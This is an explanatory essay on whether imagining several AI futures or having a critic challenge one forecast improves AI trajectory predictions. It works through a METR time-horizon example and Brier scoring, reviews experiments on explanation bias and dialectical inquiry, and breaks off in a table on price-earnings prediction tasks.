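# Several imagined futures or one criticised forecast: which improves predictions about AI more?

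## What is being compared, and how is a better forecast recognised?

AI trajectory forecasts are dated, checkable predictions about what AI systems will be able to do, how widely people will use them and what effects they will have. Governments, companies and researchers plan around these forecasts. Forecasters tend to make the mistake of settling early on one outcome, the focal hypothesis, and judging how likely it is without thinking much about the alternatives.

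Two common remedies, both older than modern AI, are the multiple-scenario method and devil's advocacy. In the first, forecasters work out several plausible futures before they give any probabilities. In the second, they keep a single forecast and someone is assigned to argue against it. A forecaster can use both, but they involve different work, and it is far from obvious that either makes predictions more accurate.

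### One question, worked both ways

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, publishes a measure of AI ability called the time horizon. Its staff estimate how long skilled people need for a set of tasks, mostly in software, run an AI agent on the same tasks, and fit a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which that curve crosses 50%. This length measures a task's difficulty, and an agent may finish a two-hour task in minutes. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the longest horizon among public models at about 27 hours in November 2026, doubling about every 3.6 months.

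One example question is whether METR will report, by 31 December 2027, a 50% time horizon of at least 200 hours (five working weeks) for a public model. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will pass 200 hours in early October 2027 and reach about 350 by the end of the year. But horizons grew more slowly from 2019 through 2025, doubling a little less than twice a year, according to Cotra (2026) in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. At seven months per doubling, the horizon would reach about 100 hours by the end of 2027.

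A scenario is a worked-out account of one way events could go, with causes and a sequence. The OECD's *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (2026) has a ready-made set of four, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. A forecaster could fill them in for the METR question like this (the percentages are invented for illustration):

| Future | How it comes about | Horizon at end of 2027 | Chance of this future | Chance of "yes" within it |
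|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | Investors cut spending, and new training methods stop paying off on long tasks | about 30 hours | 10% | 0% |
| Slows | The doubling time returns to its 2019–2025 pace | about 100 hours | 30% | 10% |
| Continues | The 3.6-month doubling holds | about 350 hours | 40% | 80% |
| Accelerates | AI systems take over much of the research that improves AI | well above 350 hours | 20% | 90% |

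Multiplying across each row and adding the results gives 0 + 0.03 + 0.32 + 0.18, or 53%. The fastest future deserves serious consideration, since Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027. The forecaster puts the probability in that future at 90%, and no higher, because METR might lack tasks long enough to measure such a system. METR already called measurements above 16 hours unreliable on its older task set.

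A scenario can't be scored for accuracy until someone attaches a probability to something checkable in it, and this final step is easy to leave out. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, and FLI, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, included it. They built four scenarios set in 2030, then had workshop participants forecast on related questions, with five or six people answering each on average. Policy scenarios often have another purpose. The UK government's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* presents five scenarios, which it says "are not predictions," as a way to find policies that work under a range of conditions.

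The other method is to criticise a single forecast. Suppose a colleague has extended the 3.6-month trend and put "yes" at 80%, and the head of the team appoints a critic. An Open University course text describes this role as an adverse critic who examines a proposal for inconsistencies, inaccuracies and irrelevancies.

The trend line treats equal multiples of task length as equal steps, which is doubtful. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The forecaster can reasonably reply that the irregularity lies between 2 and 30 minutes and that the relation is close to linear elsewhere. The critic might then question the human task times. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a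 systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version of that analysis, and the question is about what METR will report, so the error matters mainly if METR changes its method before the deadline.

Some objections are interesting but have little bearing on the question being forecast. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites data from inside AI companies: at 80% reliability, estimates of METR-style horizons were 33 times longer than the horizon OpenAI found in its own work, and 41 times longer than Google's. If that is right, it matters a lot for judging how useful the models are in an office, but little for predicting METR's next figure. A more mundane objection probably matters more to the forecast. METR warns that it may skip some releases, and a version of its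 results page whose latest logged update is from May 2026 listed three recent models without horizons. A model good enough for a "yes" could therefore exist in December 2027 with no published measurement. That possibility might bring the forecaster down from 80% to 70%.

The structural difference between the two methods is that the critic never had to say what will happen instead. A critic can show that a forecast is badly supported without showing which way it is wrong, and an error of 2.3 times in either direction is that kind of objection. On a yes-or-no question, the ten points taken from "yes" automatically go to "no". If the question had been how long the horizon will be, the critic could have undermined the forecast of 350 hours without giving the forecaster a better number.

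The multiple-scenario method has the opposite burden. The 53% depends on eight separate judgments, and a forecaster with very little idea whether progress will stall must still assign that a probability. A third procedure, dialectical inquiry, falls between the two. In it, someone counters the original plan with a full alternative based on opposite assumptions. Researchers have often tested it alongside devil's advocacy, and it is easy to confuse them, but only dialectical inquiry requires the opponent to offer an alternative.

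### Scoring the answer

The forecaster with four futures said 53% and the one with a critic said 70%. To say which did better, one needs a score, and the usual choice comes from weather forecasting. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed it as a way of checking probability forecasts that would not tempt forecasters to say something other than what they believed (Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*). Let f be the forecast probability of an event, and let o equal 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. For a question with two outcomes the Brier score is

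(f − o)² + ((1 − f) − (1 − o))²

Brier scores range from 0, the best, to 2, the worst. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) uses a 90% forecast as an example. If the event happens, the score is (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02. If it does not, the score is (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62. A 50% forecast scores 0.50 whether or not the event happens.

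The two squared terms are always equal, so many people drop one, as the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* does, which halves the score. It is worth checking which version a study uses. Even specialists make mistakes here. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) writes out both terms for a 60% forecast but gives the totals as 0.16 and 0.36 instead of 0.32 and 0.72.

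Now suppose the event has a true chance p. The forecaster scores 2(1 − f)² with probability p and 2f² with probability 1 − p, so the expected score is

p × 2(1 − f)² + (1 − p) × 2f² = 2[(f − p)² + p(1 − p)]

The term p(1 − p) is largest when p is 0.5, and no forecasting method can reduce it. A method can reduce only (f − p)², the squared distance between the forecast and the true chance, so it improves accuracy only if it moves f towards p. The expected score is lowest when f equals p, which gives forecasters a reason to report the probability they believe.

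More caution can make a forecast more or less accurate, depending on the true chance of the event. Suppose a method always makes people more cautious and lowers a forecast from 90% to 70%. If the true chance is 60%, the expected score improves from 0.66 to 0.50. If the true chance is 95%, the same change worsens the score from 0.10 to 0.22.

Nobody can observe p. By 1 January 2028 the METR question will have come out yes or no, and that one answer is weak evidence about who forecast well. In the earlier case where the true chance is 60%, a forecast of 70% is better than one of 90%, yet the 90% forecast gets the better score whenever the event happens, which is six times in ten. The better forecast's expected advantage reaches twice its standard error only after about 24 independent questions of this sort. AI questions are seldom independent, since one year of fast progress can turn a dozen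 of them to "yes" together, so the number needed is higher.

### Where the error comes from

A base rate is how often similar events have happened in the past, and a forecaster with no special insight can use it as a forecast. In Brier's example it rained on 3 of 10 occasions, so the best single forecast to repeat every time was 30%, which scores 0.42. The actual forecasts scored better, at 0.19, so the forecasters knew something beyond the base rate.

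For AI, it is hard to choose which past record to forecast from. Horizon growth from 2019 through 2025 points to "no" on the 200-hour question, while recent growth points to "yes," and both are fair readings of the past. Mellers and colleagues describe a long-standing dispute in which some people doubt that unique events can have probabilities at all, while others reply that every event is unique in some way and that its probability depends on which group of events one puts it in.

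Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 70%, about 70% occur. The same test works for ranges. In January 2026 Cotra forecast the longest 50% horizon at the end of that year, with a median of 24 hours, a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40. Over many such forecasts, the outcome should land between those two percentiles 60% of the time. (Cotra judged this particular forecast much too conservative within two months.)

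Overconfidence means giving more extreme probabilities or narrower ranges than one's knowledge supports. Brier found it in a set of 85 rain forecasts, where it rained about half the time when forecasters put the chance at 80% or more. Good calibration isn't enough by itself, because a forecaster who gives the 30% base rate every day is perfectly calibrated over those ten occasions but does not distinguish wet days from dry ones.

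Noise is random scatter in judgments, as opposed to error in one direction. Suppose the true chance is 60% and three forecasters say 45%, 60% and 75%. The outer two can each expect to score 0.045 worse than the one in the middle, but the average of the three is exactly right. This is the statistical case for combining independent forecasts, whose errors, as Mellers and colleagues note, should balance out. If all three had said 80%, averaging would have changed nothing. In general, if a forecaster's errors have an average of b and a variance of s², the expected score is

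2[b² + s² + p(1 − p)]

A method can therefore improve forecasts by reducing shared bias or scatter, and worsen them by adding either. The eight judgments in a table of futures can each add scatter, though some of it may cancel out. The results of devil's advocacy may depend heavily on who plays the critic.

### Four results that all pass for improvement

Studies of these methods tend to report that people did better, but "better" can refer to at least four things: accuracy, confidence, the number of possibilities people considered, or the quality of their decisions. The METR question shows how much these can differ. The forecaster who went from one future to four necessarily considered more possibilities. If the forecast also fell from 90% to 53%, the forecaster became less confident, but accuracy improved only if 53% is closer to the truth. And a government that now drafts rules for AI agents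 able to do five weeks of work may have made a good decision even if the answer turns out to be "no," because being unprepared would have been worse than drafting rules that weren't needed.

The laboratory experiments on imagining and explaining outcomes mostly measure confidence. Participants rate how likely an outcome seems before or after explaining how it could happen, and explaining it tends to raise the rating, an effect called explanation bias. Often there is no true answer to compare the rating with.

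Experiments on devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry tend to measure the quality of decisions. Cosier and Aplin (1980), in *A critical view of dialectical inquiry as a tool in strategic planning*, randomly assigned 32 planners from the charity United Way of America to four planning conditions, gave them all the same case and compared the quality of their reports. Cosier (1983), in *Approaches for the experimental examination of the dialectic*, likewise judges effectiveness by whether decisions improve. A good planning report and an accurate probability may well go together, but that is an assumption. *An Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Dialectical Inquiry Systems* (1978) reports that field studies up to then had found that participants reacted favourably, but had not shown that their plans or performance improved.

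Intelligence agencies teach both methods as structured analytic techniques, step-by-step procedures that make an analyst's reasoning explicit and open to checking. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* recommends them as a way to counter fixed mind-sets. Evaluations in this field have mostly measured the reasoning, for instance how many hypotheses analysts considered, and only occasionally whether the analysts turned out to be right. The corporate record of scenario planning mainly covers decisions and what managers say they learned.

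That leaves forecasting tournaments as the most direct evidence on accuracy. Mellers and colleagues collected probabilities on 199 geopolitical questions over two years and compared Brier scores question by question, so that nobody gained by picking easy ones. In the first year they randomly assigned forecasters to scenario training, probability training or no training. But they had no devil's advocacy condition, and they tested the effect of a lesson of about 45 minutes at the start of the year, rather than of having people write out four futures for each question.

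AI forecasts whose dates have passed can also be scored for accuracy, and they are about the right subject. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people to forecast the longest 80% time horizon by the end of that year (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). The median answers, which can be scored once the year ends, were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from forecasters with strong track records and 3 from the public. But the forecasters were not randomly assigned to methods, so their scores may reflect who they were, what they knew or which year they were forecasting rather than their method.

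## Why does imagining one future make it seem more likely, and what corrects this?

Explanation bias is a particular hazard in forecasting AI because people often reach a probability by working through a story of how events might go, and the story itself makes the outcome seem more likely. Psychologists have tried two remedies. Some asked people to argue against their own answer, much like a small version of devil's advocacy. Others asked people to explain a second outcome as well as the first, much like the multiple-scenario method with only two futures and a few minutes' writing.

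### How a story raises a probability

*Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) traces the first demonstration of this effect to Ross, Lepper, Strack and Steinmetz (1977). Participants read detailed case histories of psychiatric patients, then wrote explanations of why a particular event, such as suicide or a contribution to the Peace Corps, might have happened later in the patient's life. Explaining the event made them think it more likely, even though they knew it was hypothetical. Ross and colleagues compared participants' judgments with one another, not with what the patients later did.

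Other researchers have since found the bias in judgments about sport, elections and theories of social behaviour. It also affects people's expectations of themselves. Students who explained why they might do well on an upcoming set of anagrams then expected to do better. In one experiment, people were still more confident in a theory a week after explaining it.

Imagining an event may make it seem more likely even without writing an explanation. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports an experiment with 97 undergraduates before the 1976 US presidential election. Those who imagined Jimmy Carter winning thought a Carter victory more likely. Carter did win, so this shift would have improved their Brier scores, but the same process would have worsened them if they had imagined Gerald Ford winning.

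There are two main explanations for this effect. Carroll's is availability, the tendency to judge how likely an event is by how easily it comes to mind. Imagining an event makes it come to mind more easily. This shortcut is usually sensible, because common events are easier to recall than rare ones. It misleads people when something else has made the event easy to recall, such as an experimenter's recent question about it.

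Hirt and Markman summarise the other account, which comes from Koehler (1991). A person asked to explain one hypothesis has to assume for the moment that it is true. They then judge how well it fits the evidence while still assuming it is true. Often it fits well, and they take this as a sign that the hypothesis is likely, without asking how well the same evidence fits other hypotheses. Someone explaining how METR's time horizon could reach 200 hours by the end of 2027 will notice that a 3.6-month doubling time fits this story, though it fits equally well with a story in which the doubling continues until the middle of 2027 and then slows down.

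The two accounts suggest somewhat different corrections. If the problem is which facts come to mind, people need to recall facts that point to a different outcome. If the problem is that people temporarily assume the imagined future will happen, imagining almost any other outcome might be enough to make them drop that assumption.

### Arguing against one's own answer

The best-known early test of a correction is *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980), which used general-knowledge questions so the researchers could score every answer. They recruited 73 paid volunteers and analysed the answers of 68. Each question had two options (were the Sabines part of ancient India or ancient Rome?), and participants chose one and gave a probability between 50% and 100% that they were right. They answered one set of ten questions in the ordinary way. For each question in a second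 set, they first listed every reason they could find for and against each option in a two-by-two table, and rated each reason's strength.

| | Ordinary instructions | After listing reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Answers correct | 62.9% | 66.9% |
| Average probability given | 72.0% | 69.7% |
| Overconfidence | 9.1 points | 2.8 points |
| Brier score (0 to 2) | 0.492 | 0.418 |

The original paper uses the halved Brier score, so the table doubles it. Under ordinary instructions, participants scored barely better than if they had answered 50% every time. Listing reasons clearly improved their scores. A little under half of the gain came from better calibration. The rest came from getting more answers right and better distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, though neither of those changes was statistically reliable by itself.

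In a second experiment, Koriat and colleagues tested which part of the exercise improved calibration. They had 200 volunteers choose an answer and then write the best reason supporting it, the best reason against it, or one of each. Writing a supporting reason changed nothing, presumably because people were already thinking of one. Writing an opposing reason improved calibration. Writing one of each did not improve it significantly, which was surprising because it included the opposing reason that seemed to help.

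That last contrast is weaker than it sounds. The paper's calibration score is the average squared gap between the probabilities people gave and the share they got right, so lower is better. It fell from 0.015 to 0.009 for people who wrote an opposing reason, and from 0.012 to 0.006 for people who wrote both a supporting and an opposing reason. Both improvements were 0.006, but only the first was statistically significant. However, Koriat and colleagues then tested 44 more people, who wrote a reason for each option before choosing, and found no improvement. They suspect that once people have written a supporting reason, they tend to treat the opposing one as only a qualification of it.

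People also found it hard to argue against their own answers. Of the 66 participants told to do this, 11 wrote only or mostly reasons in favour. The improvement held whether or not these 11 were included. This difficulty is one argument for giving the job to somebody else, as groups with an assigned critic do.

In the first experiment, people's confidence rose with the strength of their first reason for the chosen answer (a correlation of 0.66). It was unrelated to the strength of their first reason against that answer (−0.02) or their first reason for the other one (0.00). People wrote down objections and rated their strength, but apparently ignored that strength when deciding how confident to be. Koriat and colleagues think that having to look for objections lowers confidence in general, while people still use the supporting reasons to decide which answers deserve more confidence.

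If that is right, writing down objections may work a bit like being told to lower every confidence estimate by a few points. In *Categorical Confidence*, Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein, two of whom had also worked on *Reasons for Confidence*, raise this worry about methods for reducing overconfidence in general. Few had worked, and those that had seemed "directive in character". They may have hinted to people which way to move their numbers without giving them a better sense of what they knew. Such a hint improves the estimates of people who are overconfident but makes everyone else's worse.

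There is some evidence against the hint theory. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) reports two experiments with 150 participants in all, one on how people interpret new evidence about social issues and the other on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. Inducing people to consider the opposite reduced bias, but according to Hirt and Markman, warning them about bias and telling them to be unbiased did not. If people only needed to know what the experimenter wanted, the plain instruction should have worked too. Both experiments measured bias in handling evidence, and neither involved forecasts.

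Stronger incentives may reduce the bias. Hirt and Markman cite a 1995 experiment by Schuette and Fazio in which participants expected the researchers to compare their judgments with an expert panel's, and expected to justify them to other participants. These participants interpreted evidence without the usual bias, though nobody had asked them to consider alternatives.

A bigger problem for Koriat's result is that later researchers had difficulty reproducing it, as Sieck, Merkle and Van Zandt (2007) note in *Option fixation*. They also describe two ways overconfidence can appear without any bias in how people search for reasons. The researchers may have chosen unusually tricky questions, or people's feeling of certainty may be well calibrated but pick up random error when they express it as a number.

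Sieck and colleagues therefore tried a different correction. They gave 184 students 30 questions about personal finance, each with two options. Some students judged the options together. Others judged each option separately, as a true-or-false statement, and the researchers then rescaled the two probabilities to sum to 1 (normalisation). For example, if a student gave 80% to one option and 40% to the other, the first became 67%. Judging the options separately reduced overconfidence, measured against the correct answers, but did not reliably change how many answers were right.

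Rating each option separately also made students take more account of how good the alternative was, which a hint to lower their numbers wouldn't do. The researchers had paired some correct answers with a tempting wrong option and others with a weak one, and confidence ought to be higher when the wrong option is weak. In the standard procedure, where students chose an answer and then rated it, the difference was only 0.15 standard deviations. When they chose an answer and then rated each option separately, it was 0.67. A forecaster should want this effect from any of these methods.

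### Explaining a second outcome

All of these questions had only two options, so an argument against one was an argument for the other. Forecasts about AI rarely have only two possible outcomes. If a forecaster has explained why progress will accelerate, do they need to explain why it will stall, or would explaining why it will continue at its current pace work as well?

Hirt and Markman tested this with questions that had more than two possible outcomes. They also set out three possible reasons why a second explanation helps, each of which leads to different predictions.

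| Account | What the second explanation does | Where the judgment should land | Confidence in it | Reasons people should give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting the difference | Brings arguments for both outcomes to mind, and people average them | Halfway between the two explained outcomes | High | The two outcomes they explained |
| Plain uncertainty | Leaves people confused | The middle of the scale | Low | Hedged ones |
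| Simulating further outcomes | Shows people that the result is hard to predict, so they try out other outcomes too | Whichever outcome is easiest to imagine, as for people who explained nothing | High | Several outcomes, including ones they never explained |

With two opposite outcomes, all three accounts can predict a judgment somewhere near the middle. A third outcome pulls them apart.

In the first study, 326 Indiana University students (307 after exclusions) read about one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter and considered whether risk-taking is related to success in the job. Each firefighter had given two risky and two cautious answers on a test, so the files showed no relationship. One group explained nothing. Three groups each explained one possible relationship (positive, negative or none), and six more each explained two of these, covering every pair in both orders. Everyone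 then rated the true relationship on a scale from 1 (highly negative) to 13 (highly positive), with 7 meaning no relationship.

Students showed the expected explanation bias. The average rating was 8.24 among those who explained nothing, 10.12 among those who explained a positive relationship and 5.87 among those who explained a negative one. All six groups that gave two explanations averaged between 8.24 and 8.93, and none differed reliably from the group that explained nothing.

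The ratings don't fit well with the idea that students who wrote two explanations averaged them. Students who explained only "no relationship" gave an average rating of 8.10. Averaging should produce about 9.1 for "positive" plus "none" and about 7.0 for "negative" plus "none", but the actual averages were about 8.5 and 8.4. Uncertainty also explains the results poorly. It predicts ratings of 7 and lower confidence, but the ratings were reliably above 7, and students with two explanations were about as confident as everyone else and hedged no more in their written reasons.

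Students who had explained two relationships also mentioned more relationships in their reasons, an average of 1.58 against 1.29 for those who had explained one. The students who had explained two were as likely to mention a relationship they hadn't explained as one they had. Students who had explained nothing mentioned 1.55 on average, so the second explanation seems to have restored a breadth of thinking that the first had reduced.

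Hirt and Markman assessed debiasing by comparing judgments with those of a control group, so a "debiased" judgment was not necessarily accurate. They had no true answer for firefighters in general. When they asked for a correlation, the control group's average was 0.32 and the groups with two explanations gave between 0.26 and 0.33, although the files contained no relationship. Students who explained only a negative relationship gave −0.17, which is closer to zero than any of these.

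The second study tested whether the second outcome people explain has to differ from the first in any important way. At the University of Wisconsin–Madison, 568 students (548 after exclusions) read detailed information about two invented high school football teams, Norwood and Medway. Each student explained one of four results, a close or convincing win by either team, and most then explained another. For some, the second result was only a bigger or smaller win for the same team. Hirt and Markman combined each student's rating of who would win with the predicted score, on a standardised scale where positive numbers favour Medway.

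Students who explained a convincing Norwood win averaged −0.58, and those who explained a convincing Medway win averaged 0.40, compared with −0.17 in the control group. Students who explained two outcomes averaged between −0.01 and 0.10, depending on the pair, which was not reliably different from the control group. This was true even when both outcomes were wins by the same team.

This bears on the two accounts of explanation bias. Students also wrote down the facts they remembered and marked which team each one favoured. After two explanations of a Medway win, 69% of the facts favoured Medway; after two of a Norwood win, 56% did. Explaining a team's win therefore still led students to recall a larger share of facts favouring that team, but it didn't shift their judgments. If people simply judged by the facts that came most easily to mind, their judgments should have shifted too. The result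 better fits Koehler's idea that a second explanation of any kind makes people drop the assumption they made for the first.

This strange result is easy to overstate, though. Every pair seemed to work equally well because the study found no differences between its twelve groups, but each group had only about 29 people, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. A forecaster who writes one scenario where AI progress is fast and another where it is very fast shouldn't assume the pair will correct the forecast as well as a slow scenario would. The teams were invented, so nobody could score these forecasts for accuracy either.

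Hirt and Markman's third study ran from 20 May to 19 June 1993, early in the baseball season. They paid 115 people who knew the sport to forecast the National League East, a division of seven teams. All participants read scouting reports, and all except a control group explained how the Montreal Expos might come first. Some then explained how a second team might win. Depending on the group, this was the St. Louis Cardinals or the Chicago Cubs, both reasonable contenders; the Florida Marlins, a new team that nobody expected to do well; or a team the participant chose.

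The Philadelphia Phillies won the division. Hirt and Markman mention this but don't score the forecasts, so the last column below gives the Brier score of each group's average probability.

| What participants explained | Average probability for the Expos | Brier score of that average |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.9% | 0.42 |
| Expos | 68.6% | 0.94 |
| Expos, then Cardinals | 45.3% | 0.41 |
| Expos, then Cubs | 51.4% | 0.53 |
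| Expos, then a team of their choice | 45.1% | 0.41 |
| Expos, then Marlins | 64.5% | 0.83 |

Individual forecasts would have scored somewhat worse on average than these group means, because people's forecasts varied. The result also comes from only one division in one season. Had the Expos won, the people who explained only an Expos win would have looked most accurate. Still, this is the closest the three studies come to evidence about accuracy. It shows that explaining a plausible alternative restored the accuracy lost by explaining a single outcome, but added little or nothing beyond that.

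The study also gives the clearest sign that people considered outcomes they had not been asked to explain. Participants predicted the final position of every team. Explaining a Cardinals or Cubs win did not significantly raise the predicted position of the team explained, but it did raise that of the Phillies. These participants placed the Phillies at about 2.0 on average, compared with about 3.2 among people who had explained only the Expos or the Expos and the Marlins. The Phillies were leading the division at the time, and knowledgeable fans knew it, so the second explanation seems to have reminded people of a rival they already knew about. People forecasting AI have no league table to remind them of the leading alternative, so they may benefit less from the same exercise.

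Hirt and Markman argue that the Cubs task worked and the Marlins task didn't because people could explain a Cubs win more plausibly. When people can think of a believable way for another outcome to happen, they realise that the first was less certain than it seemed and start considering others. When they can only think of something far-fetched, they conclude that there are few plausible alternatives. Participants' rankings support this. The less plausible they found the second team, the higher the probability they gave the Expos, with a correlation of 0.43. The Marlins result is also evidence against the idea that people lower their estimates because they take a second task as a hint to do so, since the Marlins group did a second task too.

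Expertise somewhat reduced the effect of explaining a single outcome. Among people who explained only the Expos, those who knew more about baseball gave the Expos a lower probability (a correlation of −0.41).

The three studies don't show how much explaining another outcome helps a forecaster who hasn't first been pushed towards one. In each, the experimenters created the bias by asking for one explanation and then removed it by asking for another, and people who did neither task made about the same judgments as people who did both. A forecaster who comes to a question fresh may resemble the control group and gain nothing. The exercise may help someone who has spent a month writing a detailed account of how AI will take over AI research, because they are more like the people who explained the Expos.

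The control group's judgment wasn't obviously good either. It gave the Expos a 46% chance while ranking the Phillies slightly higher. If its members thought the Phillies were at least as likely to win, they gave the two teams about 92% combined. That left about 8% for five others, four of which they considered fairly plausible winners. Nobody had to give a probability for every team, so nothing prompted them to notice the inconsistency.

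Timing may also matter. Hirt and Markman describe an experiment by Anderson (1982) in which some participants explained both possible outcomes before seeing any evidence, which also reduced bias. In another experiment they describe, by Koehler (1994), people who came up with their own hypotheses considered more alternatives and were less overconfident than people who evaluated a hypothesis supplied by the researcher. Both results favour thinking of several futures before settling on a forecast, as the multiple-scenario method prescribes.

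### When looking for alternatives backfires

If people judge how likely an alternative is by how easily they can imagine it, asking them for too many alternatives should backfire. The first few come easily but later ones are harder, and people may take that difficulty as a sign that the future they already expect has few plausible alternatives.

Hirt, Kardes and Markman (2004), in *Activating a mental simulation mind-set through generation of alternatives*, describe an experiment by Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) on hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an event that it was predictable all along. Participants read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas and listed ways it could have turned out differently. Listing two alternatives reduced hindsight bias, but listing ten, which participants found difficult, increased it.

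The same thing can happen with beliefs people have good reason to abandon. In studies of belief perseverance, researchers give participants information, later reveal that it was false, and find that people still believe what they concluded from it. *Belief Perseverance* reports two experiments that varied how many reasons participants had to list. In one, participants listed reasons for an alternative to the outcome they had read about. Those who listed many ended up believing more strongly in the original outcome than both those who listed few and those who did the standard procedure.

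The other experiment reversed the task. People who listed many reasons for the original outcome believed in it less and no longer showed any perseverance. It seems that listing many reasons for something can weaken belief in it. Both experiments compared how likely different groups thought the reported outcome was after they learned the truth about it, so they provide no evidence on the accuracy of forecasts.

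Hirt and colleagues looked for this effect in forecasting, and also asked whether practice at thinking of alternatives on one topic carries over to another. They recruited 240 students who knew about basketball and analysed 228. Apart from a control group, all of them explained how the Portland Trail Blazers could win their division. One group then explained a win by the Los Angeles Lakers, a strong rival, and this brought estimates for Portland back to about the control group's level. (A similar exercise with the hapless Los Angeles Clippers pushed them up.)

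Four other groups named challengers from outside basketball before giving their probability for Portland. They named either two or eight serious challengers to the favourite in an American football championship or in a vote for the best television sitcom. People rated naming two as modestly easier than naming eight (7.2 against 6.3). Those who had named two gave Portland a lower probability than those who had named eight, even when the challengers were sitcoms.

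This held only for people low in need for structure, who are fairly comfortable with ambiguity and unpredictability. Among people high in need for structure, nothing carried over to basketball. On the football and sitcom questions themselves, they did the opposite, giving the favourite a lower probability after naming eight challengers than after naming two, apparently because they went by the number of names on the list.

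The evidence for transfer is also ambiguous, because the test compared two challengers with eight. A difference between them could mean that two lowered the estimate for Portland or that eight raised it. After explaining a Lakers win, people low in need for structure put Portland's chances below the control group's. Hirt and colleagues did not compare any of the probabilities with the final standings, so it is unclear whether these people corrected a bias that everyone shared or went too far.

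A forecaster should work out a few futures that seem plausible and stop before it gets hard. But how easily someone can imagine a future depends as much on the person as on the world. Someone who knows a lot about AI research and little about economics will find it easier to picture a new training method than investors losing patience, though that is a poor guide to which is more likely. When an alternative is hard to construct, it is worth checking whether the facts make it unlikely or the forecaster doesn't know enough of them.

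In most of these experiments the researchers supplied the outcomes. Forecasters usually have to come up with their own, either one at a time or several together. Two experiments, with 204 psychology students and 219 business students, compared these approaches using a short case about suspected employee theft at a fast-food chain. Some students gave a single explanation of the problem. Others gave one, imagined that it was wrong, and gave another. The rest were told at the start to develop two explanations that could both be good.

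In both experiments, students who gave two explanations were less willing to act without further information than students who gave one. Students who developed both explanations together had more confidence in the second than those who developed them one after the other, and no less in the first. That is useful if the aim is to take two futures seriously, because a second story written only after imagining that the first is wrong can easily become an afterthought. In the first experiment, however, students who developed both together wanted to ask fewer questions about the case, perhaps because two good explanations felt like enough. The case had no correct answer, so there was no way to tell which students had understood it best.

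## What happened when a counter-plan and a devil's advocate were tested side by side?

In a line of studies that began in 1969, business-school researchers compared devil's advocacy with dialectical inquiry, in which someone sets a full counter-plan against the original. These studies came closer to a direct test of the two remedies than the experiments on explanation bias, which never compared them. If working out an alternative is what helps, people given a counter-plan should do better than people given only criticism.

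### Is the alternative needed?

*An empirical investigation of dialectical inquiry in group problem-solving technologies* (Simko, 1992) describes how Mason brought dialectical inquiry into management research. Mason was working with a company whose top executives had split into two groups with almost opposite views of how to run it. They had to decide before anyone could test either group's assumptions. Mason presented both plans in a structured debate and showed that every figure in the company's ordinary operating data, such as profits and return on investment, could support either plan. The executives disagreed about what to assume, though they had thought they disagreed about the data. After the debate, they drew up a new plan.

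In Koehler's account of explanation bias, people never ask whether the evidence fits another story equally well. A counter-plan built from the same data makes that error harder to commit.

In *Dialectical Inquiry in Strategic Planning* (1981), Cosier questioned whether the counter-plan is necessary. He accepted that several field studies supported dialectical inquiry but found them inconclusive, and noted that other studies favoured devil's advocacy. He suggested that the benefit might come from examining a plan's assumptions, which a critic can do without proposing an alternative. If he is right, a forecaster could skip most of the work of writing several futures.

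Mitroff, who had developed dialectical inquiry with Mason, replied that Cosier was testing the wrong thing. He saw the method as a way for people with a stake in a decision to discover, through heated debate, options they had missed. He thought that experiments might be better for choosing between options once the list was reasonably complete. The field studies couldn't settle the disagreement because, as Simko points out, they didn't compare dialectical inquiry with any other method.

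Part of this dispute is about what counts as success. AI forecasters want to discover futures they have missed, but they also have to give probabilities that will prove more or less accurate. Cosier's experiments are more relevant to giving probabilities.

### Predicting a number with an opponent's help

Many of the early experiments used a task called multiple-cue probability learning, in which participants predict a number from a few related facts, called cues. In *Effects of the expert, devil's advocate, and dialectical inquiry methods* (Schwenk and Cosier, 1980), participants predicted a company's price-earnings ratio, which is its share price divided by its earnings per share. The cues were three other ratios, which measured short-term assets against short-term debts, how quickly the company sells its inventory, and debt against equity.

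The researcher decides how closely each cue is related to the answer and how much of the answer is random, so nobody can predict perfectly. In each round, a participant sees the cues for one company, makes a prediction and then usually learns the true value. Over many rounds, people can work out how much weight to give each cue. The researcher compares their predictions with the true values, so this task measures accuracy.

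Researchers compared the methods by varying the advice that came with the cues. The baseline was the expert approach, in which nobody challenges the expert's advice. Schwenk (1984), in *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses*, describes this approach as the traditional way of making strategic decisions, based on analyses and proposals by staff experts.

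Suppose a company's price-earnings ratio depends almost entirely on how quickly it sells its stock, and one company's true ratio is 14.

| Condition | What the participant might read |
|---|---|
| Expert | "Short-term assets matter most, so I predict 18." |
| Dialectical inquiry | The expert's advice, plus "Debt matters most, so I predict 20." |
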